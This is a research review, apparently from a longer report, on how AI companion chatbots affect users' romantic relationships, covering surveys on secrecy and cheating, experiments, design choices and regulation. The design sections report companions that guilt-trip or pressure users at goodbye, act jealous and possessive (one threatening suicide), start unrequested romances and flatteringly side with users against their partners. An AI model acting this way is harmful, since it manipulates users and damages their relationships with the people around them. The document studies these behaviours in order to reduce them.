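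Even this design would not settle whether companion use affects relationship quality. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the effect of lasting traits such as personality, but not the effect of events around the time they started using a companion. Losing a job, for example, could lead someone to start using a companion and strain their relationship in the same month. Aalto University's study of Replika users had this limitation. It compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 people in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app.

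Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could recruit partnered people who already use a companion, ask a randomly chosen half to stop for a month, and then ask both partners about the relationship. By a common formula, the survey's difference in stability is about 0.35 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size four times out of five, the trial would need about 130 people in each group.

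A trial like this would have its own problems. Some users grieve when they lose a companion and may be harder to live with for a while, so stopping could look harmful in the first month. A month may also be too short to repair a relationship that had been weakening for a year. And people willing to give up their companion are probably less attached to it than those who would refuse.

Changes that companies make to their products could provide the missing evidence, because users do not choose when they happen. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, the change affected people in good and bad relationships alike. If researchers had already been following Replika users and their partners, they could have compared them with couples in which someone used a different app. The investment model predicts that when a companion becomes less appealing, the user's commitment to their human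 partner rises because their alternatives are worse. If users clearly missed what they had lost but their commitment stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the companion had been competing with the partner.

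## Secrecy, jealousy and infidelity

The partner who doesn't use an AI companion can also become less committed, even when the user's own commitment has not changed. Partners decide how much to rely on each other based on how the other behaves. Someone who discovers their partner's hidden romance with a chatbot may rely on that partner less, and then treat them in ways that lower the user's commitment too.

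### How commitment passes between partners

In *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships*, Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) describe how partners' commitment and trust can strengthen each other, a process they call mutual cyclical growth. Suppose Maria depends on her husband Tom because she is happy with him, has invested a lot in the marriage and sees no better option. Her dependence makes her committed, and so more willing to put the relationship ahead of what she wants at that moment. When Tom snaps at her, for example, she stays calm. Tom notices and trusts her more, which makes him more willing to depend on her, so he invests more himself and pays less attention to alternatives. As his commitment grows, he treats Maria better, and she trusts him more.

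Partners learn most about each other when their wishes conflict, because being kind then means giving something up. The resulting trust consists of believing that a partner is predictable, that they are honest and reliable, and that they care without an ulterior motive.

Wieselquist and colleagues tested the model by questioning 53 dating couples three times over about ten weeks and 65 married couples twice, a year apart. They asked, for instance, how people reacted when their partner was rude. The dating participants also listed the four most important activities in their lives and said how willing they would be to give up each one for the relationship. Nearly every predicted link appeared among answers collected at the same time, including the link between one partner's commitment and the other's trust.

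The links were weaker when the researchers used earlier answers to predict later changes. The researchers suggest that the couples changed too little for the questionnaires to detect much. The studies were also correlational, so something else, such as a good year at work, could have raised several of the measures at once. In *Attachment anxiety in daily experiences of romantic relationships*, Beck, Lemay and Witting (2024) found the same links in couples' day-to-day reports. The links were strongest among people high in attachment anxiety, who tend to worry about losing their partner.

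Wieselquist and colleagues thought the cycle could also run downward, but they did not study betrayals. If Tom finds six months of love messages between Maria and a chatbot, it mainly damages his belief that she is honest. If the cycle does run downward, he may then confide in her less, make fewer plans with her and stop overlooking her bad moods. Maria would then have reason to trust him less, and her commitment would fall even if the chatbot had never affected it.

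Secrecy or infidelity involving an AI companion could damage commitment quickly. In interviews for the Institute for Family Studies' *Slow to Build, Fast to Break*, couples described commitment as a pattern of everyday acts, such as staying loyal and making time for each other. The article argues that disloyalty and dishonesty undermine the trust relationships depend on. However, committed people are more likely to forgive a betrayal, and Wieselquist and colleagues suggest that one generous act, done without waiting for one in return, can restart a stalled cycle of trust and commitment. Giving up the companion without being asked might be such an act.

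Tom could also lose trust without discovering anything. If the chatbot's constant agreement makes Maria less patient with him, he will notice her impatience but not know the reason for it.

### Who keeps a companion secret

The survey of partnered young Americans by Willoughby and colleagues has the most detailed figures on secrecy, but they describe several different groups.

| Finding | Group |
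|---|---|
| 30% say their partner knows nothing, 11% that the partner is somewhat aware and 14% mostly aware | People who often chat or roleplay with a romantic companion |
| 50% expect a positive reaction from their partner and 16% a neutral one | Regular users |
| 32% think it is bad to keep the use secret | Regular users |
| 42% say that secrecy takes little or no effort | Frequent users |
| 69% think it important that their partner not learn the full extent | Frequent users who are hiding their use |
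| 52% say their partner would disapprove, and 34% expect harm to the relationship | Frequent users who have not told their partner everything |

The first row implies that 55% of regular users had told their partner nothing or only part of the truth. Where the partner knew something, users estimated that the partner knew, on average, roughly 37% of the truth. These figures are all users' guesses, and partners may have noticed more than users think.

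Regular users in this sense made up about 19% of the sample, so roughly 6% of all respondents were hiding a companion completely (0.19 × 0.30). The true share among young American couples is probably lower, because the survey probably overstates how many people use companions.

The report's summary applies the 69% to "users" in general, but the table uses the version from the body of the report, which makes more sense. If 69% of all regular users wanted to hide the full extent of their use from their partner, at least 14% would want to hide something their partner already knew.

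Many regular users hide their use and half expect a positive reaction, but both findings can be true. If 50% expect a positive reaction and 16% a neutral one, at most 34% expect a negative one. Secretive users who expect disapproval make up about 29% of regular users (0.55 × 0.52), which is within that limit. Many of those who expect approval probably have a partner who already knows.

That leaves about 26% of regular users who had not told their partner everything but did not say that the partner would disapprove. Some may be embarrassed, and others may think of the chats as private, like a diary. Some may never have had to bring it up, since a companion on a phone is easy to hide.

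In Canada, nearly two-thirds of people who used romantic AI companions kept it from their partner, according to an unpublished survey of 1,815 adults described in News Arena's *Does flirting with an AI companion count as cheating?* (2026). If that figure includes people who told their partner only part of the truth, it is close to the American 55%. If it excludes them, it is about double the comparable American figure.

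### Whether people call it cheating

Willoughby and colleagues asked everyone in their sample, including those who had never used a companion, whether using one counts as cheating on a partner. About a third said it does, 28% were neutral and four in ten disagreed. Thirty-seven percent thought using a romantic companion while married was acceptable, and 32% were neutral.

YouGov's *How many Britons say they have ever cheated on a partner?* reports a similar share in Britain, and VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI* reports another from a Kinsey Institute survey of single people. The Canadian figure is higher.

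| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Called it cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willoughby and colleagues | Partnered Americans aged 18 to 30 | Using an AI companion | About a third |
| YouGov | British adults | Romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot | 30% |
| Kinsey Institute, in VICE | Single people | Sexting with an AI | Nearly a third |
| Kinsey Institute, in VICE | Single people | A romantic connection with an AI | 29% |
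| Canadian survey, in News Arena | Canadian adults | A partner's use of a romantic companion | About half |

The answer options may explain much of the gap between Britain and Canada. YouGov let people say that something was "not harmless" but also not cheating. For AI chats, 41% of Britons chose this and 30% chose cheating, so 71% objected in some way. In the Canadian survey, roughly three-quarters said they would react negatively if their partner did it. The two publics therefore seem to disapprove about equally and to differ mainly over whether to call it cheating.

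People judge a relationship with a chatbot less harshly than one with a human lover. In YouGov's survey, 52% said that forming a deep emotional attachment to someone else is cheating, and 47% said the same of directly engaging with sexual content creators. For AI chats the figure was 30%, close to the 26% for flirting. In the Kinsey survey, 72% of respondents objected to sexting with a human, more than twice the share who objected to sexting with an AI, although VICE describes chatbots as "just a step behind" people in that survey.

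Respondents to the Canadian survey, however, reacted about as negatively to a romantic AI companion as to dating apps and webcamming, which involve a real person, and more negatively than to AI pornography or sex toys. That question was about feelings, whereas the other comparisons are about what to call the behavior. Someone can be as hurt by a partner's use of a chatbot as by their use of webcamming and still hesitate to call it infidelity.

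Women are more likely than men to consider AI chats cheating. In Britain, 38% of women and 22% of men did, and in Canada women were about twice as likely as men to do so. Men also report more romantic use, so in a heterosexual couple, the partner more likely to have an AI companion is also less likely to object to it.

Couples who never discuss whether an AI companion counts as cheating could easily disagree about it. If a third of people call it cheating and partners were matched at random, exactly one partner would call it cheating in about 44% of couples (2 × ⅓ × ⅔). The true figure is probably lower because real partners tend to share values. People also disagree about what counts as cheating with another person. In a survey described on the site Sex and Psychology, respondents were almost evenly split on whether a deep emotional bond with someone else is cheating, and only 84% said that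 sex with someone else is.

### Jealousy of an AI and of a person

*Examining Relationship Jealousy Towards Artificial Intelligence Using the Response Escalation Paradigm* (2024), a study from Florida Atlantic University, compared jealousy of human and AI rivals. Participants rated their jealousy in scenarios where a romantic partner had either a human or an AI rival in virtual reality, with the situation otherwise the same. Each scenario had five stages, which posed an increasing threat to the relationship. At the first stage, participants were more jealous of the human than of the AI, but their jealousy rose across the stages for both.

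This suggests that a partner may be slower to object to a chatbot than to a colleague, just as users may be slower to guard against one. By the time the partner objects, the user could have months of conversations to lose. However, the participants were responding to a scenario, and people who find real messages on a partner's phone may react more strongly than they would have predicted.

Nordmo, Næss and colleagues (2020), in *Friends, Lovers or Nothing*, randomly assigned people to read about one of two robots. One could only perform sexual acts, and the other could only have a platonic love relationship. Women expected to be more jealous if their partner got the sex robot than the platonic one. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on a theory from evolutionary psychology. The study predates today's chatbots and concerned imaginary machines with bodies, but it suggests that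 partners mind sex as well as love. Many AI companions now offer both love and sexual roleplay.

Nordmo and colleagues also found signs that people wrongly project their own feelings about robots onto their partner. If companion users do the same, the half who expect a positive reaction may be too optimistic. Those who have never raised the subject would be the most likely to be wrong.

### Open use and use by agreement

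Whether using an AI companion counts as a betrayal depends partly on what a couple has agreed. A therapist quoted by AARP compares AI companions to pornography or close emotional friendships, which one couple may accept and another may not. She also thinks using a companion can become an emotional affair if one partner turns only to the AI for support and the relationship suffers. Her view is clinical opinion, but it fits the mutual cyclical growth model, in which a partner's interpretation of an act matters as much as the act.

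A partner who knows about an AI companion has not necessarily agreed to it, so the 45% of regular users with a fully informed partner may include some who often argue with their partner about it. A partner who agreed can also change their mind, as the boyfriend of the woman on Reddit did when he was no longer comfortable with her AI companion.

In *My Dataset of Love* (Wang, 2025), two interviewees said their AI relationships did not interfere with their real-life romance or marriage, though their human partners might have disagreed. Another interviewee told her AI partner, Ming, about her real-life romantic interests and enjoyed his displays of jealousy. Being this open with a chatbot is easy because its jealousy is part of the entertainment and it cannot end the relationship.

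Couples who practice consensual non-monogamy agree that both partners may have other sexual or romantic relationships, and they don't treat these relationships as rivals to their own. In the Canadian survey, people in non-monogamous relationships were about half as likely as those in committed monogamous ones to see a partner's romantic AI companion as infidelity. Whether a couple considers a behavior infidelity can therefore depend on their rules.

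An AI companion that meets a need that the relationship doesn't may give its user less reason to leave, and if the couple agreed to it, the partner won't later discover a broken promise. A partner who accepts the companion despite some discomfort is also making a sacrifice the user can see, which could increase the user's trust.

But a user whose partner has agreed to a chatbot can still spend evenings with it instead of the partner, and can still expect a person to be as patient as the AI. The Canadian finding also concerns only what people call infidelity, not whether they stay committed. Non-monogamous people had already decided against exclusivity, so their reactions might differ from those of a monogamous couple who allow a chatbot.

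### Separating the harm of secrecy from the harm of AI use

No published data can yet separate the effects of using an AI companion from the effects of hiding that use. Willoughby and colleagues asked about both secrecy and relationship quality but did not publish the quality results separately for open and secret users. Their comparison therefore combines heavy users whose partners knew everything with those whose partners knew nothing.

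Secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole difference in stability between heavy users' relationships and other people's. In the survey, the predicted share in a highly stable relationship was 28.2% for heavy users and 42.4% for other people. If 45% of heavy users were fully open, as among regular users generally, and the open users' relationships were as stable as other people's, then only about 17% of the secretive users could be in highly stable relationships (0.45 × 42.4 + 0.55 × 17 ≈ 28). By this rough calculation, secrecy would have to account for a gap of about 25 points between open and secretive users, which is possible but large.

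The survey also could not measure the harm that mutual cyclical growth predicts when a partner discovers the chats, because it questioned only users. If the partner did not know about them, the partner's sense of betrayal cannot have made the relationship unstable. Instead, the user may have felt guilty or grown distant while hiding the chats, the companion may have weakened the relationship, or the relationship may have been in trouble before the chats began.

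A useful first step would be to split the existing results by whether users told their partners about the AI companion. If relationships were equally unstable in both groups, secrecy would probably matter little. If only the secretive users' relationships were unstable, the result would be harder to interpret, because people in bad relationships may hide more, especially if they expect an angry reaction.

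Opinion surveys have a similar problem. People asked how they would feel about a partner's AI companion may imagine finding out by accident, so their answers could reflect both the romance and the deception. An experiment could separate the two by randomly varying two details of a story: whether the partner has a romantic chatbot or a non-romantic habit that people often hide, such as gambling, and whether the partner mentioned it from the start or hid it for six months. If a hidden chatbot upset people no more than hidden gambling, and an openly used chatbot hardly bothered them, the deception would be the main problem.

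That would still measure only imagined reactions. To study real ones, researchers who followed both partners month by month could also ask about trust and record when the user's partner found out about the companion. Discovery could not explain a fall in trust before that point, though changes in the user's behavior might. A sudden fall afterward would show that the news mattered, but not whether the chatbot or the lie was responsible, because the partner would have learned about both on the same day. To separate the two, researchers would also need couples in which the user had mentioned the companion early on, and those couples may have trusted each other more from the beginning.

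## Design choices that raise or reduce the risk to relationships

A couple can agree on rules for an AI companion, but the company that makes it decides how it replies when the user says good night or mentions a spouse. Researchers have tested a few of these design choices in randomized experiments. The experiments measured things that could change before commitment to a partner does, such as time spent with the chatbot and attachment to it, but none measured commitment itself.

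### Pleas and guilt at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye before closing the chatbot in 12% to 23% of conversations with three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones.

The researchers then checked how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user in 200 short conversations on each app. After four exchanges it sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now," and two of the researchers judged whether the reply was manipulative. They counted 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The paper's summary gives a rate of 37% for all 1,200 farewells, but that average leaves out Flourish, and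 the rate across all six apps is 31%.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, and about one in eight manipulative replies described physically holding the user back.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then send one of three prepared farewells. The software chose Jessie's reply at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

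| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Demand for an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye, and because people were randomly assigned, the replies caused the difference. The reported effect of up to 14 times more engagement sounds larger than it was, since the most effective reply kept people for only 82 extra seconds on average. Someone who received that reply every night for a year, and always reacted the same way, would lose about eight hours, which is too little to take much time from a marriage.

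Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the hint, and anger for some of the extra messages after the other replies. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt had no measurable effect, but participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt could matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for two years. A user who stays up to comfort a companion while their partner waits is also putting effort into the companion, and the investment model predicts that this effort will make the companion harder to give up.

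The safer version is the researchers' comparison message, a plain goodbye that wished the user a calm and peaceful day. The audit does not show that companies wrote the manipulative replies on purpose. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a language model playing a character may copy dramatic goodbyes from fiction. Companies can test for such replies and remove them, whatever their origin.

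### Jealous and exclusive personas

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* used the same method with the same number of people, so the two studies probably describe the same group.

One woman told her Character.AI companion that she had a boyfriend. It asked why she had another man, so she began calling him her "boy best friend," which made its replies slightly friendlier. When she visited her boyfriend's city, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else and what he did for her. One read, "I could be better." In terms of the investment model, these messages presented the companion as a better alternative while she was investing in her boyfriend.

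Jealousy in an AI companion can drive users away. One woman disliked her companion's jealous messages. Another woman's companion told her not to wear a dress to a party because it would attract attention, and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. She was badly frightened and is now afraid to try another AI relationship. A persona this unpleasant is a poor alternative to a partner, so it may do less harm to commitment than one that is always kind. Other users, including one of Wang's interviewees, enjoy a display of jealousy as part of the fiction. No experiment appears to have measured how a companion's jealousy affects couples, and it could either raise or reduce the risk to their relationships.

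Companies create some jealous personas themselves, and users create others. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Ani, an anime companion for its chatbot Grok. News outlets soon reported that Ani's instructions described an extremely jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. The possessive character in Chen and Hiniker's study was created by another user, who based it on a figure from a book. To prevent jealous personas, a company would have to check the characters its users create as well as its own.

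When a user mentions a boyfriend, a safer companion would ask how he is, as a friend might. People who want jealousy in a story could still ask for it. No one has tested whether this would protect real relationships.

### Unprompted messages and romantic advances

A companion that sends the first message is harder to ignore than one that waits for the user to open the app. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she also took them as a sign that it needed company. Another participant reopened an app after several years to look at her old chats for the study, and her companion wrote that it had missed her.

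Some companions also make the first romantic move. One woman's AI relationship began when her chatbot ended an essay by thanking its "human partner" and then asked whether she was willing. In *Large Language Lovers*, several people described chatbots that suddenly called them "wife" or "husband," and none of the 13 interviewees had set out to start a romance. People who already have a partner and would never have looked for an AI companion could find themselves in a romance this way.

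Companions also prolong conversations by ending each message with a question. Before one student left for school, his companion asked him to tell it that night how his day had gone. Many couples have that conversation over dinner, so a companion that asks first could displace it.

A safer companion would leave notifications off until the user turns them on, and would not start a romance the user had not asked for. Chen and Hiniker similarly recommend that companions match the intimacy the user shows instead of always increasing it. They also point out that loving couples do not end every remark with a question. Their recommendations come from interviews, and no published experiment seems to have compared companions with and without these features.

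### Taking the user's side against a partner

Constant agreement has the strongest evidence of harm of all the features here. In the experiments by Ibrahim and Cheng and their colleagues, it lowered people's satisfaction with others and their willingness to make up after a quarrel. Chen and Hiniker's interviews show how this can happen in a couple. One woman said that when she described a problem with her boyfriend, her AI companion would tell her that she was right and he was wrong. She liked having someone on her side, so she turned to it more often.

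A companion can have this effect without openly criticizing a partner. When another participant's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand what the concert meant to her and promised to support her even if nobody else did. A similar reply to a complaint about a spouse would make the companion look like the better listener.

When a user describes a dispute with their partner, a safer companion would sympathize without judging who is right, since it has heard only one side. It would also ask how the partner might describe the dispute. This cannot be a fixed rule, because some partners are violent or controlling, and asking an abused woman to consider her husband's point of view could help keep her in danger. The companion would first have to detect signs of abuse, and it would have only the user's account as evidence.

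### Claims to have feelings and needs

Some companions ask for care as well as give it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it feared he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another companion insisted that it really existed.

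A companion that claims to have feelings may seem more real, and so be a better alternative to a human partner. A user who looks after it also invests in it, and may end up paying. One participant's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her daily allowance of free messages, after which the app charged for more.

A companion can ask how a user's exam went without claiming it was lonely while the user was away. Most users already believe such claims are fiction, so removing them might not change anything. The best evidence comes from an experiment that varied these claims together with other signs of closeness.

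### The relationship-seeking trial

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. The warm versions displayed emotion, claimed to have had their own experiences and expressed interest in building a relationship.

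The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the census, and randomly assigned each to one version. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without access to their earlier chats. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table shows how many more points users of the relationship-seeking versions scored than users of the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

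| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (not significant) |

The extra attachment brought no measurable benefit. Over four weeks of short chats, the warm versions made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. On a measure of loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favor of the warm versions, which was not significant. The confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so any harm to people's social lives was probably tiny, though longer or heavier use could still do more.

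The warm versions also lost some of their appeal. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to see something end.

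Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, at 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the unmodified model and 1 is the warmest. People found the warmest version less appealing, so a company that made an extremely warm companion a little less warm could make its users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 other models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already more than halfway to the level that produced the most attachment.

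Access to earlier chats made little difference, although memory seems central to companionship. Participants who used a warm version of the companion felt it knew them even when it kept no record of their conversations. Changing how a companion talks might therefore reduce attachment more than deleting its memory.

For couples, the trial's main gap is that it included no questions about romantic partners. The chats were also much shorter than a heavy user's, and participants had not chosen a companion. A cold design also has a drawback. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to their AI at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

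### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reducing automatic agreement ranks first because the experiments on it measured outcomes closest to a couple's life. The experiments on plain goodbyes are equally solid, but they measured only what happened in the chat.

| Remedy | Best evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Less automatic agreement | Experiments on satisfaction with other people and willingness to make up | Tested, though not in couples |
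| Plain goodbyes | Experiments on how long people stay | Tested for time only |
| A less relationship-seeking style | Four-week trial of attachment and well-being | Lowers attachment, no measured gain in well-being |
| Reminders that it is an AI | Experiment in which a label reduced closeness to a stranger | Untested on companion users |
| Presenting the partner's side | Flattering replies mention the other person less | Untested by itself |
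| Breaks and time limits | Surveys that link heavy use to less time with people | Untested |
| Encouragement to talk to the partner | Users' own accounts | Untested |
| A setting for users with partners | None | Untested |

**Reminders.** Lawmakers favor reminders that a companion is an AI, but users usually know this already. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, and that her messages still moved him deeply. A woman in *Large Language Lovers* felt attached to her companion while knowing that he was not human and did not love her back. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students who believed their partner was an AI felt less close to it than students who believed they were talking to a person. Reminding users of something they already know should have a smaller effect.

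Reminders that a companion isn't human might backfire. When safety measures changed how a chatbot replied, people in *Large Language Lovers* described the companion as "censored" or "lobotomized," and one said the change took away their ability to cope. Some moved their companion to a platform with fewer restrictions. Reminders that work could also remove a benefit. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike gave it more credit for improving their relationships. This evidence is indirect, and no published trial appears to have compared companion users who receive reminders with users who don't.

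**Breaks and time limits.** Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 randomized trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues, *Love, Actually?*, which found that for some groups, investing in an AI companion takes time and energy away from relationships with other people. This finding strengthens the case for limiting use, but it does not show that limits work, and a user who reaches the limit on one app can open another.

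Reminders to take a break usually appear after two or three hours of continuous use, so they would miss most of the use that could affect a couple. In the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, the average Character.AI user chatted for roughly half an hour to an hour a day. Someone who talked to a companion for 90 minutes every evening instead of to their spouse would spend about 550 hours a year with it and never see the reminder. A limit that the user sets, such as no chats after ten at night, would fit a couple's life better, but it is also untested.

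**Encouragement to talk to the partner.** Companions sometimes encourage users to see other people, but the message can be mixed. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, then added that she would always have it until then. A clearer prompt might ask whether the user has told their partner about a worry, and later how the conversation went. Several people in *Large Language Lovers* said that letting out their feelings to a companion made them better company for others, but the study did not include their partners. To test such a prompt, researchers would have to ask both partners whether the conversation happened.

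**A setting for users with partners.** A user could tell the app that they have a partner, and the companion would avoid jealousy, romantic advances and comparisons with that person. The Character.AI user whose companion jealously objected to her boyfriend had already told it about him, so a companion needs instructions on how to behave as well as the information. The setting would do little for people who want a romance with the AI, since they could turn it off. It would help most when a user came for something else, such as help with work, and the conversation drifted toward romance. It would not give the partner any information.

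Chen and Hiniker cite several papers that call for more research on how AI companions affect people and communities, including Kim Malfacini's 2025 paper on the risks, benefits and design of companion AI. Zhang and colleagues want companions that support users' human relationships. Companies could quickly test most of the untested design ideas by giving different versions of an app to randomly chosen users.

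### What the law requires

Of the three sets of rules compared here, only China's mentions damage to a user's relationships. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | All users, at least every three hours | All users, with extra notices at signs of dependence |
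| Reminder about time spent | Known minors, every three hours | None | All users, every two hours of continuous use |
| Rule on leaving a chat | None | None | The service must stop when the user asks to leave |
| Rule on relationships | None | None | Ban on certain conduct that damages them |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship, but does not address the user's relationships with other people. For adults who know they are talking to an AI, its main protection is that operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but a spouse would have little basis to sue because the law creates no duty that concerns couples.

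An earlier draft went further, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, and to give every user a reminder at least every three hours. The rule against encouraging more use might have covered chatbots that plead with users to stay when they say goodbye, but the final law leaves it out.

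New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, covers adults as well as minors. Operators must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law does not restrict how a companion talks about a user's partner or responds to a farewell.

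China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on July 15, 2026. They respond to risks, including emotional dependency, that the law firm Latham & Watkins says earlier Chinese rules did not fully address. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether the draft would cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text exempts work assistants and similar tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction, so a general assistant that someone treats as a romantic partner may fall within the rules.

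Translations differ on the meaning of the relationship clause in Article 8. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation by a law firm, the clause bans pandering to users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists pandering, inducing dependence and undermining relationships as alternatives. If the Japanese version is right, a companion that damaged a marriage without making the user dependent would not break the rule.

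According to City-Yuwa's translation, Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, and Article 14 prohibits them from offering virtual partners to minors. Article 19 requires providers to let users leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and not to obstruct this by continuing the conversation. This seems to rule out a companion answering a goodbye by hinting that there is one more thing to say, at least when the goodbye counts as a request to leave.

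The clause on relationships would be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that an app had damaged a user's relationships, and researchers have not been able to show such damage even for couples on average. Article 30 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) for providers that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one, and up to twice that if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators can also order a service to stop, which would be a greater threat to a large company than a fine.

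### Company policies

Companies can change their products faster than legislators can change the law. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would support mature content for age-verified adults, but it abandoned the plan in March 2026. *Large Language Lovers* attributes this partly to concerns such as overattachment and companies' power over intimate conversations. Kirk and colleagues note that several large providers now let users choose between a warm tone and a more professional one. They warn that this choice is more than a matter of taste, since a warmer style made people in their trial see the AI more as a friend than as a tool. Neither policy directly addresses how a chatbot should treat a user's partner.

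A change meant to improve a product can hurt users who have become attached to it. *Large Language Lovers* studied a Reddit community where, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, a large share of posts came to discuss model changes and how to undo their effects. The tone of the posts, which had been slowly improving, began to decline. Some users preferred the new model because it flattered them less. Advance notice of a change would help the others prepare, and China's rules require notice when a provider plans to shut down a service.

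### Objections to safer design

Adults may choose relationships other people think unwise, and some partnered users have thought carefully about theirs. At least five of the 13 people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* had a human partner. One man's wife did not mind his companion and liked how happy it made him. A woman whose husband once asked her to give hers up told him that her love for it was a different kind and took nothing away from him. One couple included the AI in some of their intimate moments. A rule that treated all these companions as threats would override decisions the couples had made themselves.

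In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026) compares Chinese and American rules and argues that the main difference is that American laws leave the form of the relationship to the user and step in only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and aim to protect their ties to other people. One risk of the Chinese approach is that a regulator who applied the English version of the clause literally could penalize a chatbot that helped a woman decide to leave a violent husband, because it would have damaged a real relationship.

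The autonomy objection is strong against time limits that users cannot change or a ban on romance for adults, but weak against plain goodbyes. Most of the people who kept writing to Jessie after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, so a plain goodbye respects their choice better. Users can also still ask for notifications and romantic advances if these are off by default. Respecting users' autonomy does not determine what they owe a partner, but the couple should decide that, not the company.

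A less affectionate companion might be worse for someone who has nobody else. Taking a companion away can clearly hurt. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a man named Mike compares losing Anne, his companion on the app Soulmate, which closed in 2023, to losing the love of his life. The benefit may not last, though, since Aalto University researchers found both comfort and signs of growing distress among Replika users.

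Most of the changes supported by evidence would take little away from lonely users. These users do not need a companion that begs them to stay. In the month-long trial, participants who talked to the warmest versions of Llama were no less lonely at the end, and participants came to like the colder versions more over the weeks. But the trial drew on the general population, so its average results may not apply to isolated people. A company could keep a warm tone for everyone and remove only the guilt, jealousy and pressure.

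**Revenue.** A company whose companion lets users leave without pressure may lose income to one whose companion doesn't. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulation also drives users away. They showed 1,137 adults a farewell exchange on a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a plain reply, 70 after a plea that the companion needed the user and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the crudest tactics.

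Kirk and colleagues' results suggest another commercial reason for restraint. Companies often train models on people's reactions to a single conversation, when a warm style is most appealing, but users who stay for months may prefer a less intense one.

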